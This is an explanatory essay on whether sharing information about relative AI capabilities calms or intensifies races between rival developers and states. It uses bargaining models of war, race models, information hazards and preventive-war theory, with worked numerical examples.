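# Whether transparency about relative AI capabilities calms or intensifies races

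## The question and the terms it turns on

An AI race is a competition between rival developers to be the first to build advanced artificial intelligence. The developers may be companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or states, above all the United States and China. *AI race*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, classes AI races as "winner-take-all" technology races, in which the team that finishes first gets all or most of the benefit. Rivals in such a race have incomplete knowledge of each other, and researchers disagree about whether better knowledge would make the competition safer. Bargaining theorists, who study why states fight when a deal would leave both better off, argue that revealing hidden strength makes war less likely. In some mathematical models of races, however, teams cut safety more once they know the gap between them.

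Suppose that two rival states each have a laboratory that runs capability evaluations on the country's best AI models. These are structured tests of what a model can do, including dangerous tasks such as breaking into computer networks. One state's model completes 70 of 100 such tasks and the other's completes 40. Neither government knows the other's score, and an official proposes that they exchange scores. The state with 70 is the leader, the state with 40 is the laggard, and the difference between their models' capabilities is the gap, or relative capability.

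Real proposals come close to this. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the two governments share evaluations, testing protocols and ways of reducing risk, without negotiating limits. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

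The swap might calm both governments. The laggard may have overrated itself, and a government that knows it would lose a confrontation in cyberspace has less reason to start one. The leader may have feared that its rival was level with it, and once it sees the rival's 40, it can take another month for safety testing.

It might also alarm them. The laggard now has proof that a model can do 70 of the tasks, and knows how far behind it is. It may respond by dropping safety tests, stealing the leader's model, or sabotaging the leader's data centres before the gap grows. If the laggard had scored 65, much closer to the leader than the leader's intelligence services believed, the leader might have hurried too.

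### Three dangers that "race" runs together

People who worry about the race may fear quite different things. Some fear that the rivals will fight, through war or sabotage such as a cyberattack on a data centre. This danger depends on what each state thinks it could gain by force and how it interprets the other's actions. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, adds that conflict could start by accident. An AI system could issue a false warning or take an unintended action in cyberspace, and the other government, with little time to respond and little trust in its rival, could treat it as an attack and retaliate.

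Others mean a shared disaster, in which an accident with the technology harms every competitor, whoever caused it. For example, a developer in a hurry might skip its tests and release a system that does damage in other countries as well as its own.

Two rivals could also keep all their safety tests and still bring a dangerous technology forward by years by adding money and staff, which would leave everyone else less time to prepare. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gives a military example in which weapons come in generations and a country cannot keep secret more than about one generation beyond its enemy's level. If the leader introduces new generations faster, its lead does not grow, because the enemy uses the leaked advances to follow. Both countries just get weapons that make war more destructive sooner than they otherwise would.

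A single disclosure can push these dangers in opposite directions. If the laggard learns that it is 30 tasks behind, it might drop a plan to provoke the leader, which lowers the risk of war. But it might also move its best engineers from safety testing to catching up, which raises the risk of a shared disaster and leads the leader to speed up when it notices. Saying that transparency "calmed the race" would then be accurate about the risk of war, but not about the risk of disaster or the pace of development. The opposite can also happen. A leader that discovers it has a wide lead might spend longer on safety, while the laggard sees the same gap and decides it has to act before it is too late.

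Bostrom calls this sort of risk an information hazard, which he defines as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Two of Bostrom's types fit the swap especially well. In an idea hazard, a general idea causes harm even without detailed plans. Demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes someone else more likely to succeed in building one, and a score of 70 might encourage the laggard in the same way. In an attention hazard, drawing attention to something causes harm, even if it is already public. A list of the abilities the leader tests for most carefully would show the laggard which ones the leader finds most threatening.

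Bostrom catalogues these harms but does not try to weigh them against the benefits of information. The label is therefore a reason to examine a disclosure, but it does not settle whether secrecy would be better.

### What rivals could reveal

Transparency here means that rivals have reliable knowledge of each other. This excludes boasts, and also rumours that happen to be true. What the knowledge is about also matters.

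A developer's level of capability is what its best model can do today. The 70 and the 40 are levels, and the gap is the difference between them.

Pace is how fast a developer's models are improving, including whether the developer has stopped. A single score doesn't show pace, because a laggard that scores 40 now may have scored 38 a year ago, or 10. A leader that has promised to pause can also present the same tested model, with the same score, whether or not it is secretly training the next one. To learn the pace, rivals need repeated scores or a view of the inputs, such as the computing power used in a training run. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, expect that research on ways to verify computing power would do little to advance AI capabilities. They also point out that verification can be designed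 to reveal only limited information. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, lets member states fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, which limits what they can see.

Safety findings cover what goes wrong with AI systems, how to test for it and what prevents it. The notification system for AI incidents described in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) would share findings of this kind, since a government can report an accident without reporting its best model's scores. The United States set a precedent for such sharing in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising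 sensitive weapons information.

With AI, information about safety is harder to separate from information about capabilities. To find out the most a model can do, testers use techniques that draw out its best performance, such as instructing it to "think step by step", and these techniques also improve its performance in ordinary use. A state that explains how it tests for danger may therefore show its rival how to get more from its own models. Safety talks can also reveal how advanced a state's AI is. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports the view of former officials that such talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, which they count in the talks' favour. Officials in Beijing presumably recognise this too, and may disclose less as a result.

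One announcement often covers several of these. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. Rivals learned something about Anthropic's level and about a danger, but much less about Anthropic's pace.

### Games, equilibria and who knows what

Much of the argument about transparency uses game theory. A game-theoretic model is a simplified description of a situation in which each party's result depends on what the others do. The modeller names the players, lists each one's choices, states what each one knows, and assigns each player a number, called the payoff, for how much they value each possible outcome. The modeller can then work out which choices fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that the outcome may be one that no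 player intended. This makes the method attractive for studying races, where everyone may end up worse off than they hoped.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a finished model. Each can spend three more months on safety testing or release it now. The payoffs in this table are illustrative, with A's listed first in each cell.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
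| **A rushes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A does better by testing (3 against 2). If B rushes, A does better by rushing (1 against 0). The same goes for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Leaving aside randomized strategies, this game has two, one where both test and one where both rush. Both developers prefer the one where both test, but if each expects the other to rush, neither can get there alone.

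A's better choice then depends on how likely A thinks B is to test. Call this probability p. Testing gives A an average payoff of 3p, and rushing gives 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, so testing is better only when p is above one half.

Developers can reach an equilibrium without doing this arithmetic. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) suggest in *Racing to the Precipice*, an early model of an AI race, that each team might reduce its safety little by little in response to the others doing the same.

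Private information is something one side knows about itself that the other side does not know. Suppose B may be short of cash. If it is, it gets 4 instead of 2 from having the market to itself, so it rushes whatever A does. Only B knows the state of its accounts.

If A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B is short of cash, A cannot put the chance of B testing above 40 per cent, so A rushes. If B in fact has plenty of cash, it foresees this and rushes too, though both could have tested had B been able to show A its accounts. If A instead thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is short of cash, A can reasonably test, and B tests too if it has plenty of cash. But if B's accounts then show that it is short of cash, A switches from testing to rushing. Disclosure can therefore make A more or less careful, depending on what A believed before and what the accounts show.

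Race models usually compare three cases. With no information, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With private information, each team knows only its own, and with public information, all teams know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues think the no-information case was close to the real state of AI research when they wrote, because teams knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was.

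It also matters whether the rivals know what the others know. In game theory, a fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on indefinitely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows. Once one of them tells the whole group, the fact becomes common knowledge.

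For A and B, the difference can decide the outcome. In the earlier case, A starts out 60 per cent sure that B is short of cash. B in fact has plenty, and A learns this from a leaked document without B knowing about the leak. Both developers now know that B can afford to test. But B still thinks that A suspects it of being short of cash, so B expects A to rush, and rushes itself. A can follow that reasoning, so it rushes too. A published audit would have let them avoid this, because B would have known that A had read it. Spying and open exchange between rival states can therefore have different effects even when they reveal the same number.

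Transparency can also pose what Bostrom calls a recognition hazard, where a useful pretence survives only as long as nobody publicly acknowledges what everybody knows. A government might tolerate being behind while the matter stays vague, but find that much harder once capability scores are official.

### Enmity, and the difference between states and companies

How much risk a developer will take to win depends on how bad it would be to lose. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity, written e. They set a team's payoff at 1 if it builds AI successfully, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They leave aside values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

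In the model, a team's safety level, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) and is also the probability that the AI causes no disaster if that team wins. Winning with safety s is worth s on average, and losing to a perfectly safe rival is worth 1 − e, so a team's enmity, e, acts as a tolerance for risk. A team with e = 0.3 would rather win with a 25 per cent chance of disaster, which is worth 0.75 to it, than lose to a perfectly safe rival, which is worth 0.7. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second has high enmity in this sense, even if its staff are friendly with the competition.

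The players in such a model are "teams", which can be states or companies. Modellers can treat the two alike because both balance caution against speed, both lose something when a rival wins, and neither can rely on a rival's promises.

Races between companies differ from races between governments because companies do not go to war with each other. A race between governments could make conflict between great powers more likely, as the EA Forum page notes. Bostrom distinguishes the two cases, using "enemy hazard" when information strengthens someone who may want to do harm and "competitiveness hazard" when it strengthens a competitor who may wish nobody harm. Disclosures between companies therefore matter mainly for the risk of shared disaster and the speed of the race, while disclosures between states also matter for the risk of war.

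Companies also answer to governments, which can enforce a contract or block a product. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, and Anthropic took Fable 5 off the market until the government lifted the controls on it. Nobody can give the United States and China an order like that. Companies may also cooperate for reasons that have little to do with rivalry between their countries. Bucknall and colleagues mention firms that depend on each other in a supply chain, or that need compatible products to stay in a market.

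States are also less unified than they are in the models. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which much of the best knowledge about the risks of advanced AI sits in companies, universities and specialist groups, while governments have the authority to make policy and manage a crisis. The leader in the opening example might have to get its 70 from a company with its own reasons to keep the number secret. The two largest players also may not want the same prize. In the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, analysts discuss how the two countries' AI strategies differ. To the extent that they do, a gap in test scores may matter less to each government than it would in a model with a single finish line.

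## How revealing strength can prevent war

The best-known argument that transparency calms rivals comes from political science research on war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states with sensible leaders fight. The two sides could have agreed beforehand to whatever division of territory or influence the war produced, without losing lives and money in a war. So a full explanation of war has to include what stopped the two sides from finding a deal they both preferred, not just a state's expectation that it would gain by fighting.

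### The bargaining range

In Fearon's illustration, two people divide $100. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each person more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight.

More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1. Let p now be the probability that state A wins a war against state B, and let c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> be the war's cost to each. War is worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B, so both prefer to war any deal that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the total cost of the war, so such a deal exists as long as war costs something.

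The result needs three assumptions. First, both states know there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Second, their leaders don't prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a certain share of the same average value. Third, the states can divide the prize as finely as they like, and this assumption is the hardest to defend when the prize is advanced AI.

Disagreement about strength can hide the bargaining range. If both people in the $100 example feel sure of winning, each values a fight at $80, and no split gives both of them that much. The historian Geoffrey Blainey treated such disagreements as central to the outbreak of war. Fearon thinks this explanation is incomplete. Two fully rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so their estimates can differ only because each has private information. But they could share that information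 and find the bargaining range, so a complete explanation must include why they don't.

Fearon argues that leaders want peace but also want good terms. A state that seems strong gets better offers, so a weak state has a reason to claim to be strong. Rivals know this and ignore such claims. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already written that there would certainly be some bluster from St Petersburg.

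That case concerned Russia's willingness to fight. Fearon's example for capability is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their army. Telling the Russians this would have achieved nothing, because they had no reason to believe it. Explaining how Japan meant to win might have convinced them, but it would also have helped them prepare.

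A state can make its strength believable by doing something that a weaker state would not want to copy, such as mobilizing troops. But such actions can themselves bring war closer. A test result that the rival can check might show strength just as believably at less risk. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that soldiers and leaders have often found ways to reveal their capabilities credibly and with little sacrifice. On Lindsey's account, strong states willingly show their strength when doing so would not change who wins, but strong and weak states both hide their capabilities when victory depends on strategy.

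### What disclosure changes

*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, by Slantchev and Tarar, uses a small model that makes the effect of disclosure easy to calculate. The numbers here are illustrative. A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. A wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. A knows whether it is strong or weak, but B does not. A is unhappy with the present division, so B makes it one offer, which A either accepts or answers with war.

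A strong A expects 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting, so it accepts any offer of at least 60. A weak A expects 40 − 10 = 30, so it accepts any offer of at least 30. If a strong A fights, B expects 30 − 10 = 20. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak.

| B's offer | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A accepts, B keeps 70 | A fights, B expects 20 | 45 |
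| 60 | A accepts, B keeps 40 | A accepts, B keeps 40 | 40 |

B offers 30, and war follows half the time. Offering 60 would guarantee peace, but B does better on average by offering 30 and risking war.

If B learns which A it faces, it offers 60 to a strong A and 30 to a weak one. Both accept, so there is no war. On average, B gets 55 instead of 45, but A gains nothing, since a strong A gets 60 whether it fights or settles. The side whose strength is revealed is therefore not necessarily the side that benefits. A gains nothing here because only B can make an offer. If the two could bargain, they might share the gain from avoiding war.

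A weak A can also lose by revealing its weakness. Let q be the probability B gives to A being strong. Offering 30 is worth 20q + 70(1 − q) = 70 − 50q to B, and offering 60 is worth 40, so B prefers to offer 60 once q is above 0.6. There is then no war to prevent, and a weak A gets 60 instead of the 30 it would get by revealing its weakness.

Weak states hide their capabilities or bluff so that rivals will overestimate them. A state that is behind in AI, but whose rival thinks it is nearly level, would likewise have good reason to refuse to exchange capability scores. Its silence protects it only while strong states also stay silent. If they all proved their strength, the rival would take silence as a sign of weakness.

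Partial information can be worse than none. Suppose B initially puts the probability that A is strong at q = 0.7 and offers 60, which even a strong A would accept. An inconclusive leaked report then lowers q to 0.5, and B cuts its offer to 30. If A is in fact strong, it rejects the lower offer and the two go to war.

### Arming in secret

So far A's strength has been fixed. In practice states choose how much to arm, and Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, show that this choice can itself create uncertainty about strength. In their models, two states start with no private information, invest in military capacity, and then bargain. Across a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about how much it has armed, even though this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori think this explains why states spend so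 much on secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

To see how this happens, suppose that in the worked example A starts out weak and can secretly spend 20 to become strong. If B were certain that A had armed, B would offer 60, and A would do better to save the 20 and collect the 60 anyway. If B were certain that A had not armed, B would offer 30, and A would do better to arm, reject the offer and fight, which would leave it with 60 − 20 = 40. Since neither certainty can last, the two settle into a pattern in which A arms with probability 0.6 and B makes the low offer two-thirds of the time. War breaks out whenever an armed A receives a low offer, which happens 40 per cent of the time.

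If inspectors let B see whether A has armed, the two sides avoid war, because B offers 60 to an armed A and 30 to an unarmed one. But A now arms every time, since 60 − 20 is more than 30. On average each side ends up with 40, as before. In this example, transparency prevents war but leads to more arming, which for AI would mean a faster race.

In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2013) raise a related worry about institutions that settle disputes. If an institution makes war less likely, entering a dispute becomes less risky, which may encourage states to arm and to pick quarrels.

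Arming in the open can show rivals how strong a state is. In the model of Kydd (2000), in *Arms races and arms control*, two states have a conflict of interest, and it is uncertain whether at least one of them can sustain higher military spending. An arms race helps to resolve that uncertainty. Kydd concludes that arms races do not necessarily make war more likely, and may make it less likely by reducing uncertainty about relative power. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, draw a different point from Kydd's work, that states which others see as fairly weak tend to arm in private to get better terms. An arms race that each side can observe may therefore be less likely to lead to war than a private build-up of the same size.

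### The dispute over mutual optimism

Political scientists call it mutual optimism when both sides expect to do well in a war. Fey and Ramsay argued in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational states, and they use a game of dice to explain why.

Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Alice might think a 4 is good enough, since it beats half the numbers Bob could have. But if Bob reasons the same way, he will play only with a 4 or more, so her 4 can at best tie. She should therefore hold out for a 5. Bob can work this out and will hold out for a 5 too, so a 5 can at best tie as well. That leaves only the 6s, and if both have a 6, they tie and each loses the fee, so they never play. Similarly, a state that sees its rival ready to fight should conclude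 that it has underestimated the rival or overestimated itself.

The argument depends on two conditions: war happens only if both sides choose it, and either side can always fall back on a settlement. Fey and Ramsay chose these conditions to isolate mutual optimism from other causes of war, and did not claim that they hold in every crisis.

Slantchev and Tarar object that the result depends entirely on the conditions, which allow one state to impose peace on another that would rather fight. In the offer model, war occurs exactly when B is confident enough to make the low offer and A is strong enough to refuse it, a combination they call mutual optimism.

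Fey and Ramsay had pointed out a problem with that model. Once A refuses 30, B knows that A is strong, and B would rather concede 60 than fight. The war seems to happen only because the rules forbid a second offer. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if B could always prevent the war by reopening talks, it would never have to concede anything, and A would be stuck with the present division. B learns something from a refusal only because refusing carries a risk of war. They also show that when A can have three levels of strength instead of two, B may remain optimistic after a refusal and make a second offer that is still too low.

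Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, answered that only A has private information in this model, so only one side can be optimistic in the ordinary sense. B merely hopes that A will take its offer. They compare this to offices that two students share. If the light is on in offices with only one student as well as in offices with both, the presence of both does not explain why it is on.

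Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, then studied crises in which either side can start a war alone. They find that some risk of war remains if there is any chance that even one country is optimistic. In one example directly relevant to transparency, each of two countries has a new weapon, only a defence against it, or neither. The three cases are equally likely, and each country knows only its own. Peace gives each country half the prize. The table gives a country's chance of winning, with its own position on the left and its rival's along the top.

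| | Rival has weapon | Rival has defence | Rival has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapon** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Defence** | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Neither** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose war lowers each country's payoff by 0.05. Two countries with only the defence leave each other alone, even though war looks slightly better than peace on average: each has about a 0.57 chance of winning, which makes war look worth about 0.52. Each expects a rival with the weapon to attack anyway, so its own decision matters only if the rival lacks the weapon. Against such a rival, its chance of winning is 0.5, so war is worth 0.45, which is less than peace.

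Now suppose that one of the two countries learns everything, for example through a very good spy, and the other knows that it has. An informed country with the weapon would no longer attack a rival that has the defence, because it would probably lose. The uninformed country can work out that its rival will no longer start the one fight that favours the uninformed side, so it has to start the war itself to get that fight. The average of 0.57 applies again, and it attacks. Fey and Ramsay prove that wherever both sides are optimistic, even if they are at peace, giving full information to only one of them produces war.

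If both countries learn everything, two countries with the defence stay at peace because they see that their chances are even. But a country with the weapon still attacks one with neither, because war gives it 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 and peace gives it only 0.5. Only a better offer could stop it. In Fearon's model too, revealing strength works by changing the terms the other side will offer. If the terms are fixed, the stronger side may just learn that it can win.

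Neither camp denies that private information can lead to war. They disagree about whether to call the cause optimism on both sides, and the case for disclosure in the worked example holds either way. Historical evidence is unlikely to settle the disagreement soon. As Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* notes, researchers have usually had to infer how optimistic leaders were after the war, and such inferences are hard to check.

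### When advanced AI is the prize

In a dispute between states, AI can be a source of strength or the thing they are competing for. Fearon's model suits the first case better. If two governments are arguing over territory, trade or cyberattacks, the quality of their AI affects who would win a confrontation, and they can still divide what they are arguing about. A state that learns it has overrated itself can ask for less. A government can also reveal its strength without giving away its plans. For example, it can prove that its model completes 70 of 100 hacking tasks without listing the weaknesses it has found in its rival's networks, which the rival would then repair.

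It is hard to estimate a country's chance of winning a war from a capability score. Fearon accepts that analysts with the same facts may disagree about who is likely to win because the world is complicated, though he counts this as a limit on their rationality. They could disagree widely when the war involves a weapon that nobody has used in a major war. Two governments might agree that their scores are 70 and 40 and still both expect to win.

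The model fits less well when the states are competing for the technology itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to treat such a race as bargaining over shares of a pie, because the winner may suddenly gain a very large advantage over everyone else. They cite Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

Fearon doubted that many of the prizes that seem impossible to divide really are. States can pay each other or link one issue to another. They can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts. When France and Prussia quarrelled over who should sit on the Spanish throne, two candidates could in principle have alternated as king. Custom and domestic politics ruled this out, rather than anything inherent in the throne.

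By this reasoning, two sides can still share the prize of a race that only one of them wins. If advanced AI mainly brings money, medicines or useful software, the winner can give the loser some of the income or access to the system. Learning who is likely to win then helps them agree on how to divide the gains, much as in the $100 example, and the objection from Emery-Xu and colleagues is much weaker.

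Revealing strength does not remove the risk of war when the prize is power over the loser. A state that could disarm its rival at will has nothing equally valuable to offer in exchange for the rival's submission. Any share it promised would last only as long as it chose to honor the promise. Better information about today's capabilities does not solve this commitment problem. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for superintelligence, finds both private information and commitment problems dangerous, but commitment problems more so.

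Emery-Xu and colleagues have another reason for setting the bargaining model aside. An acceptable offer can prevent a war but not a disaster that harms both sides, and each state controls much of the risk of such a disaster through the care it takes. How revealing a capability gap affects that risk depends on how much safety each side gives up once it knows how far ahead or behind it is.

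## When a revealed lead invites a preventive attack

The commitment problem can lead to war well before either side could disarm the other at will. If one state is about to become much stronger, its rival has no reason to trust a promise of restraint and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning, which political scientists call a preventive war. Fearon shows that such a war can start even when both states fully agree on who is stronger.

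### When waiting is worse than fighting

Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 100 a year for the next ten years. A war would destroy a tenth of its value, and the winner would keep the rest. A is developing an AI system that will raise its chance of winning a war from 0.4 this year to 0.8 next year and every year after. Both states know all of this. The numbers are illustrative.

If B attacks now, it expects 0.6 × 90 = 54 a year, or 540 in total. If B waits, A can then expect 0.8 × 90 = 72 a year from fighting, so A will accept no less and B will keep at most 28 a year. Even if A hands over everything in the first year, B gets only 100 + 9 × 28 = 352 by waiting, so it attacks.

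The war is still wasteful. A expects 36 a year from it, so both states would be better off with a ten-year deal that gave A 40 and B 60. But next year A would be strong enough to insist on 72, and B has no way to hold A to the deal.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition under which bargaining breaks down: the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. For states that care about the distant future almost as much as the present, B attacks if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys 10 per cent of the prize, a rise of just over 0.11 is enough. If it destroys 30 per cent, the rise has to exceed 0.43, so B would accept the shift in the example, because it would expect 42 a year from war and 44 from the worse peace.

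By this reasoning, the attacks to worry about are those in which the attacker would lose little, as might be true of a cyberattack on a data centre. A nuclear war would destroy so much that few shifts in power could justify it. Powell's model fits cyberattacks only loosely, because in the model a war settles the matter for good, while the owner of a damaged data centre can repair it and retaliate.

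The speed of A's gain matters as well as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning rises by 0.1 a year over four years instead of jumping by 0.4. While A is still weak, it can prevent an attack by giving B everything for three years and 91 in the fourth. B then gets 559 over the decade, slightly more than the 540 it expects from attacking, so it stays at peace. A leader whose AI improves gradually has time to make such concessions. It would have much less time in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an explosion like this could quickly give one state a decisive advantage.

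In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it dislikes the peace it will later have to accept, not because it expects to be invaded. In 1914, German leaders feared that growing military power would let Russia push harder in the Balkans at Austria's expense. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint there, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this reasoning caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it did make them more willing to risk war.

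A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. A leader in AI might similarly share access to its models or the chips they run on, though a rival would have to believe that the access would last.

### Whether the rising state can stop

More information can bring such a war closer. In Powell's example, British leaders in the 1930s were unsure how much Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly confident that they faced an adversary they would rather fight than satisfy. In the bargaining models of the previous section, a state that learns the truth makes a better offer, but Britain learned that no offer it was willing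 to make would satisfy Hitler.

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) are more hopeful about transparency because they assume a different source of shifts in power. In the example, A's power grows whatever anyone does, as it might through economic growth. Debs and Monteiro argue that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a state can decide not to make. A state has no reason to start investing if its rival would see the investment and attack, so they find that peace prevails when the investment is perfectly transparent.

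In the same example, suppose A must choose whether to start its AI project. B normally gives A 36 a year, just enough to keep it from fighting. If B sees the project begin, it attacks, and A still expects 36 a year but has also paid for the project, so A is better off not starting. If A can hide the project until it is finished, it gets 36 in the first year and 72 a year after that.

B knows that A is tempted, so B may attack on suspicion. Attacking is worth 540 to B. Leaving A alone is worth 640 if A has no secret project, but only 64 + 9 × 28 = 316 if it has one. B therefore attacks once it thinks the chance of a secret project is above about 31 per cent. If B attacks on a well-founded estimate of 35 per cent, it will be wrong about two times in three.

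Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where the United States went to war over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. A response on the political science blog Duck of Minerva identifies the model's main innovation as the time lag between a state's investment and its effect on who would win. The other state can attack during that lag.

So the effect of revealing an AI project depends partly on whether its government could stop it. A government can decide not to fund a huge training run, or forbid one, but it has much less control over progress that comes from thousands of companies and researchers pursuing ordinary commercial goals. If a laggard sees a shift coming that the leader could not stop, Fearon's grimmer version applies.

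### How close the rival seems

Neither version explains much about timing. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state trying to build nuclear weapons while another state watches. The programme has two stages, and the observer only sometimes learns which stage it has reached. In the cases they focus on, the observer would rather attack than let a second-stage programme continue, but would tolerate a first-stage one.

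If the observer hears nothing, its suspicion grows. Suppose the programme has a 20 per cent chance each year of completing the first stage and a 10 per cent chance of completing the second once it gets there. By Bas and Coe's formula, the observer should put the chance that the programme is in its second stage at 18 per cent after one year without news and 52 per cent after four. The observer may eventually attack without any new evidence, and may then find that the programme was still in its first stage.

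A report that the programme is still in its first stage delays an attack, because the observer's suspicion returns to zero and has to build again. A report that the programme has reached the second stage leads to an immediate attack.

Bas and Coe find that better monitoring generally makes the observer more patient and reduces the number of mistaken wars. But it also detects more programmes that really are close to success, and the overall risk of war generally rises, except when monitoring is poor and the observer is quick to attack. In that case war becomes less likely, but the programme may be more likely to succeed, because evidence of its slow progress leads the observer to keep delaying an attack. Someone who mainly wants to prevent war and someone who mainly wants to stop the weapon could therefore disagree about whether to improve monitoring.

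In the same model, if the second stage becomes much easier, the observer usually attacks so much sooner that the programme becomes less likely to succeed. This is a disturbing result for technologies whose last stage is quick. The observer also waits less when an attack has fewer drawbacks for it or when the shift in power would be larger, and both lead to more mistaken wars.

Historical cases fit the emphasis on timing, although preventive attacks are rare. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, attacks occurred in about 6 per cent of Bas and Coe's cases when intelligence estimated that a nuclear programme was less than four years from success, and in 1.9 per cent when success seemed further off. States were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed less than four years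 away. The estimates come mostly from American intelligence, even where the likely attacker was another country, and Bas and Coe had to make tentative judgements about recent cases such as Iran.

"Close" is easier to define for nuclear weapons than for AI. Levy observes in *Preventive War* that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke an attack when they cross an important military threshold, and cites the Israeli strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. AI has no equivalent of a first bomb, but governments might create a threshold, for instance by treating a certain evaluation score as the point at which a model becomes intolerable. Scores just below the threshold would then be reassuring for a while, but crossing it could start a crisis even if the model had barely changed.

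Instead of attacking, a state can offer its rival a deal to stop the programme. In later work on such deals, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach one when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and less likely in between. A late deal has to be more generous, and a state that expects one will refuse an early offer. A laggard that negotiates only once the leader's progress looks alarming may therefore encourage the leader to keep going until it reaches that point.

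### Inspections that help an attacker

Any deal to limit a weapon needs some way to check compliance, but checking can itself make an attack easier. An inspector who counts missiles at their bases also learns where the missiles are. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Often no arrangement does both. Coe and Vaynman find that this trade-off undermined arms control in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War.

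Fearon's analysis of surprise attacks explains why the second half of the trade-off is so serious. He compares two states to gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The more a state gains by attacking first, the better the peace has to be to keep it from attacking. If the advantage is large enough, no division of the prize satisfies both states. Powell shows that this resembles a preventive war, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first and so loses power by waiting.

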